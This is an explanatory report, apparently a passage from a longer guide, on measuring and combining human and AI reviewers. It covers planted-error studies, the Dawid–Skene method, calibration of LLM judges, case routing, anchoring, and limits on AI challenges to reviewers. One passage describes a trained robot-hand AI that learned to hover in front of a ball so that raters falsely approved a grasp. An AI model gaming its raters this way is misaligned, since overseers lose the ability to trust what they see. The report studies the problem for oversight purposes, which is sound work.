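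The other measurement comes from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* received reports of clinical trials into which researchers had inserted errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that the trials had already been published and that the researchers removed anything that would identify the authors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each of the three reports contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. On average, they found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors.

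A preprint from October 2026, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, tests 15 language models on the same task. GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. (Their averages for major errors alone work out to 29–33%.) Even the weakest model found more than half of the errors. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, who led the study, concluded that he would no longer review papers without AI.

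The gap is large, but the comparison favors the models. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejecting the paper. The computer scientist Nihar Shah points out in the report that a language model keeps looking. The models could also draw on guidelines for clinical trials that were not yet in general use in 2008. To test whether the models had memorized the original papers, Rust's team planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. Detection reached 99%, so memorization can't explain the result.

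The false alarms are harder to interpret. The models reported faults in 14–29% of papers without planted errors. Some of those faults may be real, because the most common complaint was that a paper's conclusions went beyond its results, and published papers sometimes do that. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for the human reviewers, so nobody can compare their net detection rate with a model's. The experiment is strong evidence that current models find planted errors that reviewers doing ordinary peer review overlook. It doesn't show how people would score with the same instructions, today's guidelines and a reason to keep going, which a team thinking of replacing its reviewers would need to know.

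### Why agreement does not show that reviewers are right

One of the videos in the EduPanel study explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narration placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, but it happens before the division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it blind, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge. The AI caught the mistake. A team that measured quality by agreement would have counted the experts' verdict among its best established.

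Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Among the experts, it rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they had seen the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues treat the increase as independent evidence that the AI helps experts reach more consistent judgements. The experts did become more consistent, but 12 people who have just read the same comments will tend to agree more whether the comments are right or wrong.

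When reviewers share an error, their agreement becomes weaker evidence of a fault. In the worked example, suppose that 60 of the 900 sound outputs correctly state a drug dose in micrograms, but every reviewer expects milligrams and flags them. Each reviewer also flags 30 other sound outputs at random, so her false-alarm rate is still 0.10. Two reviewers now agree on about 61 false alarms instead of 9, but still on 49 real faults. An output with two flags has a 45% chance of being faulty, about the same as an output with one. A third flag lowers the chance to 36%, because all three reviewers flag every microgram output but often don't all flag a real fault.

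This is an extreme case, but the effect is common. When Jain and colleagues tested raters, a majority vote helped far less than it would have if the raters' errors had been independent. People who take the same training course, follow the same guideline or use the same AI assistant can easily pick up the same mistakes from it.

### The Dawid–Skene method

When there is no answer key, a team can still try to estimate its reviewers' error rates from the pattern of their verdicts. The classic method is from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which used the ratings that five anaesthetists gave to 45 patients. It needs several reviewers to judge the same cases, and it works like this:

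1. Guess the true label of every output, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and draw up an error table for each reviewer, which records how often she gives each verdict on each kind of output. For yes-or-no verdicts this amounts to her sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Estimate the overall fault rate from the same guesses.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each output is faulty. A verdict from an accurate reviewer now counts for more than one from a careless reviewer.
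4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an output with a 70% chance of being faulty counts as 0.7 of a faulty output and 0.3 of a sound one. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three reviewers with the rates from the example read the same 1,000 outputs and make independent errors. About 35 outputs get three flags, 68 get two, 238 get one and 659 get none. Majority vote classifies 104 of them as faulty. Measured against the majority vote, each reviewer has a sensitivity of 78%, which is too high because her own vote helped decide which outputs counted as faulty. Step 3 partly corrects this by giving an output with two flags and one pass a 68% chance of being faulty, where majority vote had treated it as certainly faulty.

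| Stage | Fault rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 78% | 8.8% |
| After one recalculation | 9.6% | 73% | 9.9% |
| When the numbers stop changing | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| The same, but with 60 shared false alarms | 14.4% | 87% | 4.1% |

The third row is exactly right, although the method used no true answers. This is possible because, if reviewers err independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from the true state of the output. With yes-or-no verdicts, the method requires at least three reviewers, since two do not produce enough different patterns of verdicts to determine all the unknowns.

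The method fails in the last row. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. The 60 microgram outputs violate this assumption because all three reviewers flag them due to a shared misconception. The model can explain so much agreement only by treating the outputs as faulty, so it overestimates the fault rate by nearly half and rates the reviewers as much better than they are. Adding reviewers with the same misconception would make the wrong estimate appear more certain.

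The team couldn't detect the error from the verdicts alone, because the wrong estimates reproduce the observed pattern of flags perfectly. Statisticians have extended the method to allow for difficult cases or for groups of reviewers who err together, but someone has to choose which kinds of dependence to include. A simpler safeguard is to include some outputs whose true label the team knows from an outcome, and to keep those labels fixed throughout. If these outputs include a few correct doses in micrograms, the team will see that reviewers tend to flag them.

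### Correcting an automated judge when the human labels are wrong too

Developers now often have a language model judge another model's outputs, then report the share it accepts as the share that is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction from the start of this section to such judges. The method estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set for which people have supplied the correct labels, then uses those rates to adjust the raw score. The paper also calculates a margin of error that accounts for the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set.

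That margin can be wide. Suppose an automated judge has the same error rates as the reviewer in the example, and the team estimated them from 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs labeled by experts. If the judge then checks 1,000 new outputs, the corrected fault rate is 10%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Checking a million would only narrow the margin to about 9 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimates of the judge's error rates. If the experts had instead labeled a random sample of 200 new outputs, and the team had estimated the fault rate from those labels alone, the margin would have been about 4 points.

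Choi and colleagues looked for cases in which calibrating a judge saves human labels. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking the answers directly for only 6 of the 56 pairs on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. These figures already assume the best possible split of the labels and unlimited automated judgements. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. At equal precision, calibrating Sonnet 5 for this job would take four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

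Calibration can still be useful, because a team can reuse the error rates on later batches as long as the judge and the kind of work stay the same, and an automated judge can assess every output when people can only read a sample. But the saving in human effort is less certain than it appears.

So far the correction has treated the human labels as true. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also works out what happens when they aren't. If a team calibrates a judge against fallible reviewers, the resulting error rates measure agreement with those reviewers. Suppose a team calibrates a flawless judge against the reviewer from the example. She flags 160 outputs, and the judge flags only the 70 of them that are really faulty, so it appears to catch 44% of faults, while she actually catches 70%. The judge also flags the 30 faults she passed, and these count as false alarms.

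If the team knows the reviewer's own error rates, it can undo this. Let x be the number of real faults that the judge flags and y the number of sound outputs that it flags. The reviewer flags 70% of real faults and 10% of sound outputs, so the 70 outputs that both of them flag and the 30 that only the judge flags give two equations:

0.7x + 0.1y = 70

0.3x + 0.9y = 30

The solution is x = 100 and y = 0, which is right: the judge found every fault and raised no false alarms.

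This calculation, too, requires the judge's errors to be independent of the reviewer's. If the judge has learned to copy her, it flags the same 160 outputs and no others. The equations then give 240 real faults and minus 80 sound outputs, which is obviously impossible. A judge that shares only some of her misconceptions will produce a believable but wrong answer, and the judge will look better than it is. Developers run this risk when they train a judge on their reviewers' labels and then calibrate it on more labels from the same people.

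A reviewer's error rates are usually estimated from a set of cases that experts have adjudicated. Any uncertainty in these estimates carries over into everything calculated from them, and checking more outputs does not remove it. Choi and colleagues add that if a team knows nothing about its reviewers' reliability and has only one verdict per output, it generally cannot recover the true accuracy without further assumptions. They derived this result mathematically and did not test it on real reviewers. Their experiments used questions with known answers, and the answer key replaced the human checkers.

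### Errors that verdicts alone cannot reveal

In the worked example, the Dawid–Skene method has a second solution, in which 90% of the outputs are faulty and the reviewers flag 10% of the faulty ones and 70% of the sound ones. It produces exactly the same verdicts as the true solution because it only swaps the meaning of the labels. Analysts discard it by assuming that reviewers do better than chance, which is sensible but does not come from the data.

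Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They considered an observer trying to infer what a person wants from what she does, when she does not always act rationally. Any record of behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. For example, she may be pursuing her goal perfectly, or she may have the opposite goal and always choose the worst action for it. They showed that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out all the absurd ones, because some are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The observer therefore also needs assumptions about how people err or what they value.

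Their theorem concerns preferences, but reviewers' verdicts pose the same difficulty. A reviewer who flags every dose in micrograms may be mistaken about units, or she may be enforcing a hospital rule that all doses must be in milligrams so that nurses don't misread them. Her flags look the same in both cases, so the team can't tell which is true by collecting more of them. If the question is factual, an outcome will settle it. Where no outcome exists, the team can't separate the reviewer's bias from her standards without assuming something about one of them.

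Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose adding an explicit assumption about what the reviewer believes she is judging. In the experiment they use as an example, an AI was supposed to learn to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and people rated its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and approved. The usual training method would credit that approval to what the hand actually did, and so teach the AI to hover in front of the ball. If the developers knew what the raters believed, they could credit the approval to grasping instead.

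In the mathematical version, a reviewer cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour, such as whether the hand holds the ball. A human belief model has four parts:

- the list of features;
- a function that gives the strength of each feature in what the AI really did;
- a function that gives the strength that the reviewer believes each feature to have, based on what she saw;
- any restrictions that the developers already know on how she could value the features.

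The reviewer's rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by the value she places on that feature. The developers know the ratings and the believed strengths, so they can solve for the values. They then apply those values to the real strengths to find out how good the behaviour was.

Sometimes the ratings don't determine the reviewer's values. If she believes in every video that the hand either grasped and lifted the ball or did neither, her ratings show only how much she values the two together. That is enough unless the AI can do one without the other, in which case the developers don't know how she would value a grasp without a lift. Lang and Forré prove that one way to remove this ambiguity is for her beliefs across all observations to vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur. Here, one video in which she sees the hand grasp the ball without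 lifting it would be enough.

A belief model can therefore recover correct values from mistaken ratings, which averaging cannot do. But the developers must know the reviewer's beliefs, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify these precisely, or even list all the features a person cares about. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can express everything the exact one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They tentatively suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and they have not tested the proposal on real reviewers.

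If the belief model is wrong, it introduces a systematic error of its own. Suppose a rater saw that the hand was only in front of the ball, and approved because it was a promising first step. It would be a mistake to treat her approval as approval of a grasp. The developers cannot tell from her rating alone why she approved, but they could ask her whether she thought the hand had closed around the ball, or show her the same attempt from a second camera and see whether she still approves.

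## Dividing cases and exchanging opinions between reviewers and models

A team that knows how often its reviewers and its model are wrong can decide how to combine their judgments. It has to settle who judges each case, who judges first, what each sees of the other's view, and what happens when they disagree. These choices affect one another, so help that suits reviewers who see every case can harm those who see only the hard ones.

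### Who judges which case

In the most thorough arrangement, people and the model both judge every case, as the readers and the AI did in the Scottish screening study. This reveals every disagreement, but it takes at least as much human time as working without a model. Routing takes less human time because the team assigns each case to either the model or a person. Usually the model attaches a confidence score to each verdict. The team accepts the verdicts above a threshold and sends the other cases to people.

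Compared with letting the model judge everything, routing changes accuracy by:

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on those cases)

People can therefore be less accurate than the model overall and still improve the result. Suppose a model is right on 88% of 1,000 cases and people on 75%, and the team sends people the 200 cases where the model's confidence is lowest. If the confidence score were meaningless, the model would also be right on about 88% of those 200, and sending them to people would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. If the score identifies the model's weak cases, the model might be right on only 60% of them. Sending them to people then raises overall accuracy by 3 points if people still get 75% right, but lowers it by 1 point if people find the same cases hard and get 55% right. So for routing to help, the confidence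 score must track accuracy, and people and the model must tend to err on different cases.

A model's confidence score is calibrated if the model is right on about 60% of the verdicts to which it gives 60% confidence, and similarly at other confidence levels. If the team can test thresholds on cases with known answers, the score only needs to rank the cases correctly. Calibration matters when the team has to choose the threshold from the score alone. For example, a reviewer who is right on 75% of a certain kind of case should take over when the model's confidence is below 75%. If the model gives 90% confidence to verdicts that are right only 70% of the time, it will keep cases that the reviewer would have judged more accurately.

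Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on their 1,918 sentences. Their AI fact-checker divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. Their confidence score was the share of the remaining answers that gave this verdict, and it was fairly well calibrated.

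They then let people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right | Right with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

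People's accuracy also fell on the low-confidence sentences, but by 11 points compared with 32 for the AI. In the formula, 14.6% of the sentences times a lead of 10.8 points gives a gain of 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The gain may be smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure the gain. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on one particular value. The comparison would also overstate the participants' accuracy if they share some misconceptions with the human raters behind the answer key.

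Routing also leaves many errors unreviewed. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences above the threshold, so even perfect review of the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. A team that routes cases should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the confident ones. A 5% sample would be 82 sentences and would contain about six errors, enough to show that some confident verdicts are wrong but too few to measure their error rate precisely. If the score stops tracking accuracy after a change to the model, the team will find out only from such a sample.

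A model's confidence doesn't measure how well a reviewer would do. Suppose the model is 65% confident in two sentences, one about a football result and one about a clause in a foreign tax code. If reviewers are right about 85% of sentences like the first and 50% of sentences like the second, only the first should go to them. Methods called learning to defer account for this difference. They use past cases judged by both the model and the reviewer to estimate each one's chance of being right on a new case, then send the case to whichever is likelier to be right, after allowing for the human time required. These methods need many human verdicts on cases with known answers. Jain and colleagues also object that the standard versions treat the reviewer's ability as fixed, since in their own study it changed from one wave of testing to the next.

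A team could instead show a reviewer the model's score and let her decide how much weight to give it. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which human fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone, although they could have matched it by copying its answer.

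Radiologists showed a similar reluctance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI assistance brought no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. The team would then decide in advance when to rely on the AI, which these two experiments suggest people judge badly case by case.

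### Who judges first

When a person and an AI both judge a case, the usual argument for asking the person first is anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an opinion heard before forming one's own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the order with 70 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven doctors had a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise. In both groups, the system could set out where doctor and AI agreed and differed, and the points for and against each diagnosis.

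Physicians marked each answer without knowing its source. They used a 19-point scale that gave credit for plausible diagnoses, supporting and opposing findings, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A score of 85% therefore means 85% of the available marks, not that 85% of diagnoses were right.

Doctors scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, 82% when they saw it after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between the last two could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This is some evidence for showing the AI's opinion first, but it comes from one of several comparisons in a small trial.

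In the group that answered first, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. However, the AI's opinion was often not independent, because the model had seen the doctor's answers and tended to repeat them. The trial compares two orders of conversation, so it provides little evidence about having the doctor and the AI judge a case separately and comparing their verdicts afterwards.

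Everett and colleagues credit the structured exchange for the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from access to ordinary GPT-4. But some of the improvement may come from the doctors' experience with generative AI, since 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in this one.

A smaller comparison found that the order affected agreement far more than accuracy. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave doctors 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease and an AI agent named PULSE, which searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists worked serially, making a diagnosis first and revising it after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in specialist training) worked concurrently,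 with PULSE's output beside the case from the start.

Both groups ended with similar accuracy. The main diagnosis was right in 48–56% of cases for the serial doctors and 45–62% for the concurrent doctors, compared with 57% for PULSE alone. Without help, junior specialists averaged 35% and residents 23%.

PULSE was wrong on 35 of the 82 cases. The published percentages imply that each serial doctor ended up right on at most 3 of those 35, while each concurrent doctor was right on 3 to 14. The concurrent doctors also missed more of the cases that PULSE had right, 6 to 20 each compared with 4 to 10 for the serial doctors.

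Anchoring would predict the opposite, since the doctors who committed to a diagnosis first ended up closer to the AI. Perhaps a doctor who has already reached a diagnosis compares it with the AI's and simply swaps, while a doctor who has the AI's output from the start treats it as one more source. A detail in the trial by Everett and colleagues fits this explanation. Among the doctors who answered first, 14 of 43 asked the AI no further questions, yet all 14 changed something in their answers. In the AI-first group, 3 of 27 asked nothing. But the explanation is a guess, and the pattern may not recur, because the groups in the PULSE study were small and consisted of different people, half of the concurrent group were less experienced, and GPT-5.1 scored the diagnoses.

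Other evidence leans slightly against asking the person first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which clinicians who considered AI output alongside their own assessment did better than teams with a sequential hand-off. But "hand-off" can mean several things, some of which have little in common with a blind first verdict.

The better reason for a blind first verdict is to make errors measurable. Without one, a team can't tell whether a reviewer reached the right answer herself or copied it, and it can't count helpful and harmful overrides. The team should also store the first verdict permanently. If the serial doctors in the PULSE study had kept only their revised diagnoses, the record would be missing most of the disagreements, including any in which the doctor had been right. If time is short, reviewers could give a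 blind verdict on a random fifth of cases and see the model's output from the start on the others.

### What each party sees of the other's view

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show raters who receive only the cases on which the AI is unsure. They ran ten experiments at the same time, each with about 72 raters of its own. One group worked unassisted, and nine saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the main results were:

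| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3%, against 71.3% unassisted | 64.0%, against 61.5% (could be chance) | 73.3%, against 69.3% |
| The AI's verdict alone | Better | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear effect |
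| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse | No clear effect |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear effect |
| Two opposed arguments, one for each verdict | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out on sentences that the AI gets wrong 40% of the time. Quotations without a verdict were the only display that raised overall accuracy. They saved the rater some searching and let her draw her own conclusion. The opposed arguments contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and they may have failed because raters skipped them.

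The researchers then repeated the quotations experiment with more ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole routed system to 91.3%. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the quotations. In the experiments that ran side by side, quotations added 4 points to the accuracy of individual raters. The 13-point rise from 71.3% to 84.5% compares majority votes taken at different times. People who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the last one, and Jain and colleagues concede that practice may have contributed.

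A third wave of experiments shows how large that contribution could be. Unassisted raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. They were more practised by then, and some of the weaker raters may also have left. Routing the low-confidence sentences to these unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy overall. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the fullest display made raters less accurate than they were alone.

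A display that helped new reviewers can therefore become useless or harmful within the same project. A team can detect this by leaving a small random group of reviewers unassisted and comparing their accuracy with everyone else's.

Reviewers also respond differently to the same opinion depending on who they are told gave it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already carried a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were right. In one version four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. In the other only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

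Teachers who saw the harsh mark labelled as a colleague's ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who saw it labelled as an AI's. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the mark was lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

On average, these teachers rated the AI well below the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, yet they let more of its harsh mark stand. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability and responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with those low ratings. The teachers gave the ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already chosen. The evidence for the effect of the label itself is stronger, because the researchers assigned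 the label at random.

Dong and colleagues found a similar leaning in their test with planted errors, where experts caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism. A single correction rate for all errors would obscure this difference, so teams should measure harsh and lenient errors separately. They can also hide from a reviewer whether a mark came from a person or a model, at least until she has given her own.

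Once a reviewer knows the model's answer, she may look for reasons to accept it, especially if she knows that the model is usually right. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, set up this situation. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. All of them could talk to it freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

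Reading both arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The most likely explanation is a small loss on the many questions the model got right. If the model is right 75% of the time, a 6-point gain where it is wrong and a 2-point loss where it is right cancel out. A team could still want that trade if the model's errors do much more harm than its reviewers' errors.

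In the second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do it. Both groups grew more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, after their research. What they read may have persuaded them, or they may have stopped as soon as they found something that fitted the answer. Either way, their confidence was a poor signal of whether the check had worked, which matters for any procedure that treats a reviewer's research as a safeguard.

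Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential earlier experiment in which people who talked to a language model scored higher than both the model alone and unassisted people. On factual questions, those who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be partly because harder questions led to longer conversations. The researchers suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can improve the combined score without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning, but the gain shrinks as models become able to answer the questions people can. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare every oversight procedure with deferring to the model, which would have scored 75% in their first study.

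### Where a disagreement goes next

Some disagreements can be settled by checking the facts of the case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI claimed that a patient had a fever, and a doctor replied that this was not in the case. The AI withdrew the claim and pointed out that the measured temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4°F. Such a disagreement needs no further reviewer, but the team should record it as an error by the model.

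If the facts don't settle the disagreement, the easiest next step is to show the reviewer the model's evidence and ask her again, keeping both of her answers. The experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest showing sources first and holding back the model's reasoning. A comparison that lists each point of agreement and difference, like the one Everett and colleagues designed, saves the reviewer from having to find the differences herself. Their AI left the comparison out in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first, so it's safer to produce it with ordinary software than to rely on instructions to a language model.

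The next step can depend on how confident the reviewer and the model are. If the reviewer is unsure and the model is confident, the reviewer may need only to see the evidence. If both are confident, the case should go to another reviewer, who sees both positions but not which one came from the model. If both are unsure, another opinion is likely to be a guess too, so the money is better spent on new evidence, such as a further test or a call to the customer.

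A third reviewer is worth paying for only if she does better than a simple rule. In the invented set of 100 cases from the start of this report, both parties were right on 70, only the person on 8 and only the model on 15. Always siding with the model gets 15 of the 23 disputes right, or 65%, for a total of 85 correct cases. A third reviewer who is right on 80% of disputes settles about 18 of them correctly, which raises the total to 88. If she is right on only 60%, the total falls to 84, which is worse than the simple rule. Her accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't predict her accuracy on disputes well, because disputes are harder than average, so the team should test her on old disputes whose outcomes it knows.

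### Limiting how often the AI talks people out of right answers

An exchange that lets a model correct a reviewer's mistakes can also lead her to abandon a right answer. However, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) reports that few doctors changed from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Their lists of three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with the AI's help and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The doctors missed far more right diagnoses by ignoring good suggestions than by accepting bad ones. The balance may differ in other settings, so a team may want to limit changes from right to wrong answers in a way that doesn't depend on what its reviewers are like.

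One way to get such a limit is to adjust how readily the model may challenge a reviewer. Suppose the team will tolerate that, of the cases in which the reviewer's first answer was right, she ends up with a wrong one in 5%. The procedure works like this:

1. The reviewer records a blind answer.
2. If the model disagrees and its confidence is above a threshold, it opens a challenge. The two may then exchange arguments over as many rounds as they like, after which the reviewer gives her final answer. If the confidence is not above the threshold, she never sees the challenge and her first answer stands.
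3. When the outcome is known, the team looks at whether her first answer was right. If it was and the challenge led her to a wrong one, the threshold goes up by 0.19. If it was and she kept to a right answer, the threshold goes down by 0.01. If her first answer was wrong, the threshold stays where it is.

The threshold starts at 1, where the model makes no challenges. It then falls gradually until the model starts to cause harm. One harmful case raises the threshold as much as 19 harmless cases lower it, so the rises and falls balance when one case in 20, or 5%, is harmful.

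The limit can be proved in a few lines. After n cases in which the first answer was right, of which H ended badly, the threshold is 1 + 0.19H − 0.01(n − H), or 1 + 0.2H − 0.01n. A harmful case can occur only while the threshold is below 1, since no challenge appears otherwise, so the threshold always stays below 1.19. Therefore 0.2H − 0.01n is less than 0.19, and:

H < 0.05n + 0.95

In 200 such cases, the exchange can turn at most 10 right answers into wrong ones. The proof doesn't depend on how gullible the reviewer is, how persuasive the model is, or whether the cases get harder over time. The adjustment method comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 to keep a forecasting system's error rate near a chosen level as the data change.

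Counting whole conversations in step 3 matters because risk accumulates over rounds. If the team instead allowed a 5% risk in each round, and the risks were independent, a five-round conversation would overturn a right answer about 23% of the time.

A model that never challenges a reviewer also satisfies the guarantee, so the team needs a second target for how often the model should rescue a reviewer who starts out wrong. With a single threshold, the two targets can conflict, since more challenges mean more rescues and more damage. The targets are easier to reconcile when the answer is a list, such as a doctor's list of possible diagnoses, because one threshold governs which diagnoses the model may remove and another governs which it may add. The team can meet both targets by letting the model remove fewer diagnoses and add more, but this makes the lists longer, and the doctor still has to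 choose from them.

The limit is also an average, so all 10 spoiled answers could concern the same rare disease. And it depends on outcomes arriving reasonably soon, because the threshold can't be adjusted for damage that nobody has discovered. In breast screening, where follow-up takes several years, a badly set threshold could do harm for a long time before the first correction.

### Choices and warning signs

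The team can see most of the warning signs below only if it keeps first verdicts, sends people some of the cases the model is confident about, and learns the outcome of at least a sample.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties judge every case | Reveals every disagreement | Reviewers fall behind and spend less and less time on each case |
| The model judges confident cases and people judge the rest | Raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% in the study by Jain and colleagues | People no longer beat the model on the cases they receive, or errors increase in the sample of confident cases |
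| A learned rule routes cases | Takes account of what reviewers are good at | Reviewers' accuracy has moved away from the figures used to train the rule |
| The reviewer judges first | Lets the team count helpful and harmful changes | Final answers match the model's even where it is wrong, as with the serial doctors in the study by Huang and colleagues |
| The model's output is there from the start | Accuracy at least as good in the trial by Everett and colleagues | Reviewers rarely reach a right answer when the model is wrong, compared with a group that judges blind |
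| Reviewers see sources without a verdict | Helped where the AI was right and did no clear harm where it was wrong | Assisted reviewers do no better than an unassisted group |
| Reviewers see the verdict and reasoning | Largest gain where the AI is right | Accuracy falls on cases that the model gets wrong |
| Reviewers see arguments for both answers | Helped where the model was wrong in the study by Recchia and colleagues | Accuracy falls on cases that the model gets right |
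| The team hides who gave the first opinion | Removes the label that led teachers to leave harsh AI marks standing | Reviewers can guess the source from its style |
| A third reviewer settles disputes | Can recover right answers that one party already had | She is right on fewer disputes than the better party |
| A threshold limits the model's challenges | Limits how many right answers the exchange can spoil | The model almost never challenges anyone, or the damage is concentrated in one kind of case |

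## Training and updating a model on corrections that may be wrong

A correction made in a conversation becomes part of the text the model works from, and may change its answer. If developers later train on the correction, it also changes how the model answers in other conversations. If the correction is wrong, training on it can contribute to thousands of bad answers instead of one.

### How a clinician's opinion steers a diagnosis

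Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a model's answers change when a doctor shares her reasoning first. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models from 2025 or earlier, some with several settings for how long the model reasons. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. Some notes came from an expert whose list included the right diagnosis, and others imitated an inexperienced clinician who had not thought of it.

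On average, the models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given the expert's notes and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading notes. The gain probably overstates how much the models' reasoning improved, because a model could achieve it by copying the expert's list. The loss varied widely between models, with GPT-4o losing 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none.

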